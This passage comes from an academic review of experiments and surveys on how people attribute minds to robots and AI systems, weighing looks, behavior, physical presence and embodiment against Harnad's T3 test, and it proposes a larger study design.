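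The design also made an effect of looks easier to detect than an effect of gaze. Everyone rated both faces, so each person's two ratings could be compared directly, and a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations would have given an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Gaze was compared between groups of 32 and 31 people, which required a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance. Rating both faces on the same question may also have encouraged participants to contrast them. The three-point difference between the faces is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of gaze.

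The researchers excluded 23 students from the original sample of 86 for getting fewer than 90 percent of the letters right, which is a lot of people to lose from such an easy task.

Behavior affected gaze following more than looks did, but gaze following isn't a purer measure of mind attribution than the ratings, since people could also learn to follow a reliable arrow. Abubshait and Wiese suspect that the ratings show how much each face looked like something with a mind, rather than whether participants thought it had one.

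The gap between the faces nearly halved during the task. The humanlike face lost about a point and the robotlike face gained half a point, whether or not the gaze was reliable. Abubshait and Wiese suggest that people were disappointed by the humanlike face because its eyes jumped mechanically between positions, and pleasantly surprised that the robotlike face gave social signals at all. A simpler explanation is that the two faces had done the same thing 160 times each, which gave people a reason to rate them more alike. Either way, ratings made from a first glance probably exaggerate how much looks will matter later. A group that rated the faces twice without doing the task would show how much of the change came from answering again.

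### When behavior seems to matter more

Saltık, Erdil and Urgen (2021), in *Mind perception and social robots*, found almost the opposite. They showed people videos of two robots, one metallic and one more humanlike, each performing four kinds of action. People gave higher agency ratings when the robots communicated, with or without words, or acted out a biological need than when they handled an object. The robots' looks had no effect on ratings of agency or experience.

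The conflict with Abubshait and Wiese's result is smaller than it appears. Talking and moving an object differ much more than two levels of gaze reliability do, and the two robots may have differed less in perceived humanness than the two morphed faces. The choice of items could also matter. Communication is one of the capacities that make up agency in Gray and colleagues' survey, so a communicating robot would score higher on a scale with that item partly because the experimenter made it communicate.

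Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, also argue that behavior matters more, but with much more capable robots. They randomly assigned 160 people to watch one of five online videos. Four showed a Boston Dynamics robot (the humanoid Atlas or the four-legged Spot) either demonstrating its abilities or trying to do something while a person hit or pushed it. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for the two Boston Dynamics robots.

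| | Spot | Atlas | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3.76 | 3.09 | .001 |
| Consciousness | 3.45 | 2.72 | .011 |
| Experience | 2.06 | 1.57 | .013 |
| Pain | 1.75 | 1.50 | .272 |

People thus attributed more mind to Spot, the robot that looked less human. They rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas in the videos without abuse, in one of which Spot opened a door. When a person was mistreating the robots, the two got similar consciousness ratings (p = .854). Küster and colleagues infer that an unexpectedly humanlike ability appears to be a stronger cue to mind than a humanlike shape.

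The experiment can't show that Spot's higher ratings came from its abilities rather than its looks, because it varied the type of robot and whether the robot was abused, but didn't vary looks and ability independently. Spot differed from Atlas in its shape, in what it did and in how the company had filmed it. Spot also looks like a dog, and people readily credit dogs with emotions and personality, so its looks might explain the higher ratings. Küster and colleagues acknowledge that Spot resembles a dog and that they controlled for such differences imperfectly. To separate looks from ability, they would have needed Atlas to open the same door and both robots to do something equally dull.

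Shape may have mattered more in moral judgments. People thought the mistreated Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than the mistreated Spot (p = .006), even though they did not consider it more conscious.

The researchers left the Roomba out of their analyses of how people attributed minds to the robots. They used it to compare how uncomfortable people felt about robots after watching the videos. Average discomfort was 3.13 out of 9 for the Roomba, 4.22 for Atlas and 4.64 for Spot. Leaving out the Roomba also made the main comparison smaller than the planned 172 people across the four Boston Dynamics videos. A footnote gives the statistical power as 88 percent, based on all 160 participants, but the published tests imply that only 129 people were in that comparison, which lowers the power to about 80 percent.

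In one experiment, the less humanlike robot scored higher on anthropomorphism because of how the study measured it. Crowell (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, had 99 students watch a video of a conversation with either Nao or PeopleBot, a wheeled machine with a pair of grippers. Both robots followed the same script in the same voice. Participants then ranked 14 adjectives by how well they fitted the robot, including seven "anthropomorphic" ones, such as thoughtful and jealous, and seven "behavioral" ones, such as agile and energetic. The anthropomorphic adjectives ranked higher for PeopleBot than for Nao (p = .02).

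But the ranks from 1 to 14 always add up to 105, so one set of adjectives could rank higher only if the other ranked lower. If Nao seemed more agile and energetic, its thoughtfulness had to fall in the ranking, even if students found it just as thoughtful as PeopleBot. On a separate checklist, where students marked each adjective true or false, the robot's looks had no significant effect on the human traits. The robots also differed in size. PeopleBot was about five feet tall and Nao under two, and Crowell suggests that Nao may have seemed like a toy.

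The experiment's other factor was whether students were told beforehand that the robot acted on its own or that it had a human operator in another room. This changed their beliefs about the robot but not its behavior. Students ascribed more human social traits to the robot when they were told it had an operator (p = .02), perhaps because they were describing the operator.

### The same robot behavior on video and in the room

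None of these studies varied presence. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* comes closer, with three experiments on Nao that used a five-point version of Gray and colleagues' scale. In one, people saw a photograph with a description that made Nao sound either more or less like it had a mind. In another, they watched videos of Nao playing the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a person. In the last, people read one of the descriptions and then played the puzzle with Nao themselves.

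Nao had two styles of play. The social version said "we", praised or criticized moves, varied its phrases, waved and nodded, looked back and forth between the player and the game, and said that it enjoyed playing. The nonsocial version used one stock phrase for each situation, looked only at the game, and told players whether a move was optimal and that they were the 27th person to play.

| Setting | What varied | Lower condition | Higher condition |
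|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and text (78 people) | Description | 2.14 | 2.79 |
| Video (62 people) | Behavior | 1.79 | 2.39 |
| In the room (99 people) | Behavior | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| In the room (same 99 people) | Description | 2.31 | 2.50 |

The social behavior raised mind ratings by 0.60 points (0.82 standard deviations) on video and by a nonsignificant 0.19 points in the room. The paper's subtitle states that framing and behavior influence mind perception "in Virtual but not Real-World Environments".

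That claim requires the two effects to differ, and finding a significant effect in one setting but not in the other does not show that they do. When the researchers tested the difference directly, they found no significant interaction between setting and behavior (p = .107). The effect of behavior was 0.41 points smaller in the room, but a 95 percent interval calculated from the published averages runs from about 0.9 points smaller to 0.1 points larger. Being in the room might therefore have eliminated the effect of behavior, halved it or left it unchanged. The interaction between setting and description was not significant either (p = .069).

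The in-person experiment also had too few participants. The researchers chose the sample size to detect what they called a conservative, moderate effect (f² = 0.15). For two equal groups, that is about 0.77 standard deviations, almost as large as the effects they had found online. With 99 people, they had only a little over a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, the size they observed for behavior.

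The settings differed in more than presence. The video viewers were paid online workers with an average age of 39, and the people who met Nao were students in Sweden with an average age of 24. The researchers rule out age as an explanation because it did not correlate with ratings among the students, but most of the students were so close in age that a correlation would have been hard to see. Of the 232 people who completed the video survey, 170 failed an attention check, so the 62 who remained may have been unusually attentive. They watched for just over three minutes, while the students' session took about 25 minutes and included a game. Only the students had read a description of Nao's mind.

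These differences also make it hard to say whether presence itself raised the ratings. Nao averaged 2.40 in the room and 2.12 on video, and the main effect of setting was significant (p = .012). But the photograph with text averaged 2.46, about the same as the robot in the room (p = .667). If presence raises mind ratings, a still picture should not do as well as a robot that plays a game in the room. Perhaps the text made up for the lack of presence, or perhaps the videos were dull, but the data can't show which.

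The researchers suggest that a live encounter gives people so many cues that each one counts for less. This would also explain why the gap between the faces in Abubshait and Wiese's study shrank once people had seen them move. The idea is plausible, but it would mean that the weight of looks or behavior depends on how much else participants can see and hear. Weights measured with photographs and short clips would then be too high for a robot at a reception desk, although the cues might still rank in the same order.

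### Pepper and a person behind the same screen

Live performances can be almost as well controlled as videos. In Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024), *Mind Perception at Play*, 160 people between 18 and 73 sat in front of a large display that could turn transparent. Either the robot Pepper or a human actor performed an action behind it for six seconds. Four of the actions were communicative, such as waving and blowing a kiss, and four were not, such as jogging and drinking. The display then turned opaque, and participants rated the performer's agency or experience as "high" or "low".

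Participants chose "high" for agency about as often for Pepper as for the actor (p = .248), but less often for experience (p = .015). Communicative actions led to more "high" answers for experience (p < .001), though not significantly more for agency (p = .063). Participants took longer to judge Pepper than the actor on both dimensions. Communicative actions slowed their agency judgments and made the mouse's path curve further toward the answer they rejected, which Pekçetin and colleagues interpret as hesitation.

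The "high" answers don't show that people think Pepper has as much agency as a person, because they don't specify an amount, and participants may have meant high for a robot in one case and high for a human in the other. The same people also rated both performers' capacities from 1 to 7 (Pekçetin, Acarturk and Urgen, 2024, *Investigating Mind Perception in HRI through Real-Time Implicit and Explicit Measurements*). These ratings are better suited to measuring the gap, although they don't entirely remove the problem of different standards.

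The comparison of performers also combines several factors, since the actor looked human, moved like a human and was one. Every participant saw both performers do both kinds of action, so the design allows a test of whether waving affected the mind attributed to Pepper as much as the mind attributed to the actor. But the published tests examine performer and action separately. Everyone saw the performances live, so the study doesn't estimate the effect of presence. Pekçetin and colleagues propose an online version for comparison. To isolate presence, it would have to draw its participants from the same population, which the experiments with Nao did not do.

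### A study that could settle the weights

To compare how strongly physical presence, humanlike looks and humanlike behavior affect mind attribution, a study needs to vary all three. Two versions of each factor give eight conditions. Researchers should randomly assign each participant to only one condition, so that participants can't guess what varies and no factor gets the statistical advantage that looks had in Abubshait and Wiese's experiment.

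| Factor | Two versions | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The robot in the room, or the same robot on a two-way live link | Apparent size, viewpoint, sound and response delay |
| Looks | A mechanical face or a humanlike one on the same robot | Eyes, facial movements, body and voice |
| Behavior | Reactions that fit a game's events, or the same reactions at the wrong moments | Words, gestures and how often the robot reacts |

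Researchers should measure the strength of the manipulations before the main study. One separate group could rate how humanlike the robot looks in still pictures, and another could rate how humanlike its behavior is when only moving dots show the position of its head and limbs. The researchers could then choose two faces and two styles of behavior that are each, say, two points apart on a seven-point scale. A two-point difference in looks would still not be equivalent to a two-point difference in behavior, but readers would know what was being compared. Presence has no such scale, so for presence the study would measure the effect of moving this particular robot from a screen into the room.

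Researchers could use an online study to find out which versions are worth testing. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that vary in many features at once and researchers estimate how much each feature contributes. Their 1,163 participants judged how wrong it would be to harm AIs that varied in 11 features. All 11 affected the judgments, and a humanlike body and prosocial qualities, such as cooperating and recognizing emotions, had the largest effects. The study measured moral concern rather than mind attribution, and participants read about humanlike bodies rather than seeing them. But the same method with short videos could cheaply test five or six levels of looks and behavior and show where ratings flatten or reverse, as they did for Cure.

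The main outcomes should be ratings of agency and experience, with no items about communication or humanlike looks. Participants should give their ratings after at least ten minutes with the robot, since looks may influence first impressions too much.

The sample size needed depends on the question being studied. The table gives approximate standard errors, in standard deviations of the ratings, for N people spread evenly over the eight conditions. An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

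| Question | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect with 800 people |
|---|---|---|
| Does a factor matter? | 2/√N | 0.20 |
| Does one factor matter more than another? | 2.83/√N | 0.28 |
| Does one factor's effect depend on another? | 4/√N | 0.40 |

Eight hundred people, 100 per condition, would be enough to detect both a presence effect of the size the pooled studies make plausible and a drop in the effect of behavior from 0.8 standard deviations on video to 0.4 in the room. The Nao researchers recommend more than 200 people for a follow-up on their descriptions, but with 200, an interaction would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to be detected, as large as the whole effect of behavior on video.

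At 25 minutes each, 800 sessions would take more than 330 hours on one robot, which is too much for most laboratories. Eight laboratories could test 100 people each, with each laboratory running all eight conditions on a different robot. This would also show whether the weights apply to more than one robot. If they vary a lot between robots, adding robots will improve the estimate more than adding participants.

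## Testing whether a body that senses and acts matters

Even an eight-laboratory study of presence, looks and behavior could not show whether people attribute more of a mind to a machine that can perceive the physical world and act on it, because its robot would have the same cameras and motors in every condition. This ability is one meaning of "embodiment", and Harnad's T3 depends on it, but almost no experiment has varied it directly. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that compare chatbots with robots and cars, and from stories about imaginary machines.

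### Chatbots, robots and self-driving cars

If people had to see a body to attribute a mind, they would not attribute one to a computer program. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of them and rated each from 0 to 100 on two questions about agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and two about experience (feeling pain and feeling pleasure).

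Cicero, a program without a body that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest average agency rating among the AIs, 39.42. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the lowest, 21.85. People therefore attribute some agency even to an AI without a body. Experience ratings were low for every AI, from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's did not differ significantly from a rock's.

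The table compares five of the systems with ChatGPT. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences. The last column covers how wrong it would be to harm the system and how much moral concern it deserves.

| System | Body | Agency | Experience | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla self-driving car | Physical | Higher | No difference | Higher |
| Spot, a four-legged robot | Physical | Higher | No difference | Higher |
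| Sophia, a talking humanoid | Physical | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Replika, a companion chatbot | Virtual only | No difference | Higher | No difference |
| Cicero | None | Higher | No difference | Lower |

The car and Spot both sense their surroundings and move through them, and people attributed more agency to both than to ChatGPT. But people also rated Cicero higher in agency than ChatGPT, so the car's advantage may come from seeming to pursue goals without much help, which doesn't require a body. Sensing and acting seem to have mattered very little for attributions of experience. The Roomba came last even though it finds its way around furniture, and Replika scored about the same as Sophia. Ladak and colleagues suggest that Jennie scored highest because it looks lifelike and has a social purpose.

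The products compared here differ in fame and purpose as well as in their bodies. Participants were also not asked whether the car could see, although seeing is the capacity that cameras most obviously support. Adding that question would not solve the problem, because the car's description mentioned that it recognizes traffic lights, and participants could have repeated this. Cicero's agency did not differ significantly from a human toddler's, probably because toddlers are not known for planning or self-control.

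Unlike people in the survey, who read about the chatbots, participants in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) talked to one. The 46 participants, all members of the public, chatted for 15 minutes with a Replika companion named Jackie, then rated it 3.92 out of 7 for agency and 2.29 for experience. Before the chat they had rated AI in general at 4.24 and 2.31, so talking to a companion did not make people much more inclined to attribute feelings. Half the participants had first read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the others that there was no mind behind its words. Experience ratings rose by 0.11 in the first group and fell by 0.22 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

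Jackie's 2.29 looks close to the 2.55 for affect that students gave the humanoid Ray after meeting it in person, but this is not evidence that Ray's body made no difference, because the two studies used different questions and kinds of participants. Banks and Li had no robot for comparison. An experimenter could make that comparison by having the same language model speak through a phone and through a robot that can see and handle what people are talking about.

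*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants in which an AI was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient raised ratings of its mind more than calling it autonomous did. Researchers who compare a robot with a chatbot should therefore check that their descriptions don't make one of them sound more sentient.

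Attributing some mind to an AI is also different from believing that it has experiences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The median researcher put the chance that some AI already had subjective experience at 1 percent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 percent. For 2100, the median estimates were 70 percent among researchers and 60 percent among the public.

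Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No listed task got that answer from a majority of the researchers. An AI could do all three jobs mainly with words, so many people seem to associate experience with demanding uses of language as well as with bodies. The survey did not include a comparison of AIs with and without bodies, and AI has progressed for more than two years since respondents gave their estimates for the present.

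### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

Philosophers who study how ordinary people think about consciousness have used a much simpler machine, an imaginary wheeled robot named Jimmy with a video camera and two grasping arms. Participants read that Jimmy picked out a box of a particular color and moved it, then answered questions about what it saw or felt. Most were willing to say that Jimmy saw red but not that it felt pain. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) argue from such cases that ordinary people and philosophers have different ideas of subjective experience, since philosophers usually put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category.

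One objection is that participants had no other way to report that Jimmy had registered the color. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* describes how Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this with a checklist that also included "detected", "located" and "identified". Only 7 of 25 people, or 28 percent, ticked "Jimmy saw green". But only 57 percent ticked the same statement about Timmy, a human who had done the same task, and just half said that Timmy had detected green. Something about the checklist evidently made people reluctant to tick these statements.

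Sytsma repeated the test four times, changing the wording, the order and the options. The share who said that Jimmy saw the color rose from 42 percent in the first version to about 69 percent in the last (44 of 64 people, judging by the published test). The last version dropped "detected" as an option, which might have led some people to choose "saw" instead, but a majority also chose "saw" in the version before it, which still offered "detected".

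A harder problem is what people mean by "see". *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) discusses the possibility that participants meant only that Jimmy had taken in information about the box. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, compare this to a butterfly, which can see that a flower is yellow even if, as they believe, it has no experiences. Sytsma and Machery replied that if "sees red" had two meanings, participants should have split about evenly between yes and no. McLaughlin and Rose answer that a story about sorting boxes leads nearly everyone to the informational meaning. This seems a good answer, since the story gives readers no reason to wonder what red looks like to Jimmy, though a follow-up question could ask them about that.

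Jimmy's sensors may therefore lead people to say that it perceives things, but not that it feels them. Adding a face doesn't seem to change this. When Sytsma and Machery gave Jimmy a screen with changing facial expressions, people still said that it saw blue and denied that it felt pain.

Researchers disagree about why pain is different. Sytsma and Machery first proposed that people attribute experiences according to valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has it. Sytsma later doubted this and now suggests that people think of colors and pains as existing outside the mind. On this view, the robot Jimmy can see red because there is red in the room, but there is no pain for it to feel. Fiala and colleagues point to the widespread belief that robots can't feel, which people may apply when they stop to think. If so, participants would deny that any robot feels pain,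 even if the story gave it better sensors. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also concludes that using robots as "artificial experiencers" limits what such experiments can show.

None of these studies included a version of Jimmy without a camera. The obvious comparison would be a program that gets a typed list of the boxes and selects which one a conveyor belt moves. If people also said that this program saw red, Jimmy's camera could not be the reason they said Jimmy did.

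### Changing the body or what controls it

Other imaginary cases test whether people care what a thing is made of. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural it sounded to attribute mental states to a company, the Acme Corporation. Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* reports the ratings, on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for five sentences about what Acme believed, wanted, knew, intended or had decided, and from 2.1 to 4.7 for five about feelings and other experiences. Being upset about a court ruling scored 5.3, but "feeling upset" scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people consider a thing's physical makeup, and not just what it does, when they attribute experiences to it.

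Sytsma and Machery object that a company also behaves differently from a person, and that people may find talk of its joy odd because it can't smile or cry. They showed that students found it natural to say that Acme was suing a competitor (6.2) but not that it was eating a burrito (1.2). This shows that Knobe and Prinz had not ruled out behavior as an explanation for the original result, though it doesn't prove that explanation correct. An enchanted chair that could think and complain scored 5.6 when people were asked whether it could feel happy or sad, compared with 1.8 for Acme, even though a chair's body is also unlike a person's. But people may accept almost anything in a story about magic, so this result is weak evidence of what they would make of a robot with no arms or legs.

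In a 2010 study by the philosopher Bryce Huebner, people read about one of four characters, which had either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a computer processor. They then rated whether the character believed that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether it felt pain.

Belief ratings did not differ significantly between the four characters. Pain ratings were higher for the character with a human body and a human brain than for the other three. Of the 25 people who read about a human body with a processor, 11 agreed that it felt pain, as did 9 of the 23 who read about a robot body with a human brain. Replacing either part seems to have made people less sure that the character felt pain, and there was no clear sign that one part mattered more.

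In Scientific American, Knobe writes that people were more likely to attribute consciousness to a creature that looked human, whether it had a brain or a processor. The individual comparisons support this only in part. With a human brain, the human body got higher pain ratings than the robot body (p = .027), but with a processor, the two bodies did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, about feeling happy, the type of body made no significant difference with either a brain or a processor. With about 25 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more. It varied the type of body but did not test what happens when a body loses the ability to sense or act.

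Sytsma and Machery recommend comparing things that behave and function in the same way. Of these studies, McLaughlin and Rose's comes closest to doing this, and its story also comes closest to T3. Participants read about a company that makes robot babies out of silicon and steel to train teenagers in childcare. Nobody who looked after one for a full day could tell it from a real baby by its looks or behavior. The company also made robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps. Participants rated on a six-point scale whether each robot, and the living thing it copied, would feel sensations such as the pain of a bee sting or an itch when a fly landed on its nose.

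The 81 people included in the analysis attributed much less feeling to the robots than to their living counterparts (p < .001). More of them attributed these feelings to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby, even though the robot baby behaves exactly like a baby. In a second study with 170 people, those who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to be even less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, so the result doesn't seem to come from careless answers.

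The method probably exaggerated the gap, though. Everyone rated the robot and then its living twin, which encourages people to look for a difference. The story also contained repeated hints of fakery, such as "breathing-like movements" and a mechanism that turned milk into imitation feces. A better version would have each participant rate only one baby and would describe the robot's behavior in the same words as the real baby's. It could also include a silicon baby that behaves less like a real one, to show how much matching behavior raises the ratings.

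### Concern for a machine and belief in its mind

Studies of moral concern don't fill the gap in this evidence, because people don't always feel more concern for the machines to which they attribute more of a mind. In the 2025 survey, people attributed more experience to Replika than to the self-driving car or Spot, yet expressed more moral concern for the car and Spot. The large effect of a humanlike body on moral concern in the conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues therefore doesn't show that a body makes people attribute more of a mind.

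One reason might be that harming a car destroys someone's expensive property and might endanger a passenger, whether or not the car can feel anything. It is also clearer what "harm" means for a machine that someone can hit than for a chatbot. Ratings of experience and moral concern rose together across the AIs as a whole, so the two judgments are related, but researchers studying mind attribution still have to ask about it directly.

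A humanlike body also involves looks as much as ability. Prosocial qualities mattered a great deal as well, and Ladak and colleagues suggest this is because people often see AIs as threatening and may reserve their greatest concern for those with good intentions. A machine that seems well-intentioned could therefore gain sympathy without seeming any more able to feel pain.

### Do weak presence effects count against T3?

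Someone might use the experiments on presence to argue against Harnad as follows:

1. T3 adds to the typed test a body that can sense and act.
2. If such a body were important evidence of a mind, people would attribute more of a mind to a robot in front of them than to one on a screen.
3. The difference is small or uncertain.
4. The added body is therefore not important evidence, and the typed test is enough.

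The second step is based on a confusion between being nearby and being able to do things. T3 requires a lifetime of ability, and a robot has the same abilities whether people watch it in the room or by video. Someone who accepts T3 should therefore expect presence to have only a small effect, as long as the video clearly shows what the robot can do. The third step is also doubtful, since the pooled studies don't rule out a modest advantage for physical presence.

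The 2025 survey supports a better objection than the one based on presence, because it included machines that sense and act. Respondents credited the car and Spot with no more experience than ChatGPT. But a Roomba or a self-driving car has only a narrow set of abilities, and T3 requires everything a person can do. Harnad would call both toy models, like the button-pressing iCub in Ciardo and colleagues' test. People's reactions to them may be weak evidence of how people would react to a robot that could cook a meal, repair a bicycle and talk about both. Similarly, ratings of Martini and colleagues' faces stayed flat until the faces became distinctly human.

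If no existing robot is good enough to count against T3, then none is good enough to count in its favor, so someone who accepts this defense can't cite people's warmth toward a robot as support for Harnad's view.

McLaughlin and Rose get around the limits of existing robots by imagining better ones, and their results are a problem for Harnad's psychological claim that we judge other minds only by what others do. Participants knew that the robot babies behaved like real ones and still attributed much less feeling to them. But participants only read about the robots, which is different from holding one while it cries. A baby's abilities also fall far short of T3. McLaughlin and Rose chose creatures that can't talk because people tend to defer to what others say about their own feelings. People might find it harder to deny feeling to an adult robot that could describe its pain and argue with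 anyone who doubted it.

More relevant evidence could come from a robot whose abilities vary while its looks and location stay the same. For example, a participant could hide a cup and ask the robot to fetch it. In one condition, the robot would search with its own camera. In another, it would make the same movements, but the participant would know that an experimenter had typed in the cup's position. Ratings of whether the robot can see would only show whether participants had noticed this difference, so the study would also need to measure whether they attribute more wanting, planning or feeling to the robot when it uses its camera. Repeating the experiment as robots improve could show whether any difference in those ratings grows with the range of things robots can do.

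Even a large gap would not show that T3 is a good test, because a test for minds need not agree with popular judgment. McLaughlin and Rose accept that people could be wrong about robot babies. Harnad doesn't claim that a capable body guarantees feeling. In his example of a hand in a fire, from *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (National Humanities Center, 2011), a mechanism could detect the injury, pull the hand away and remember to avoid fires without feeling anything. People who say that Jimmy sees but does not feel pain draw a somewhat similar line between doing and feeling.

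Popular judgment has some relevance to T3, however, because Harnad's case for treating robots and neighbors alike rests on how people ordinarily judge one another. McLaughlin and Rose cite a different account from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave two reasons for believing that other people feel, namely that they behave as he does and have bodies like his. On Mill's account, someone who doubts that the silicon baby feels is applying the same standard to it as to humans, because every human meets both conditions and the baby meets only one.

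Harnad can reply that nobody inspects a friend's brain before believing that the friend is in pain. But people have never had to, because everyone they have met was made of the same material. Everyday life therefore can't show whether behavior alone is enough or whether people have also been assuming a body like their own. McLaughlin and Rose think that anyone who relies on behavior alone has to show why most people are wrong to care about the material. Harnad would ask them what silicon lacks that feeling requires, and they acknowledge that they know of no decisive argument that a silicon robot could not feel.
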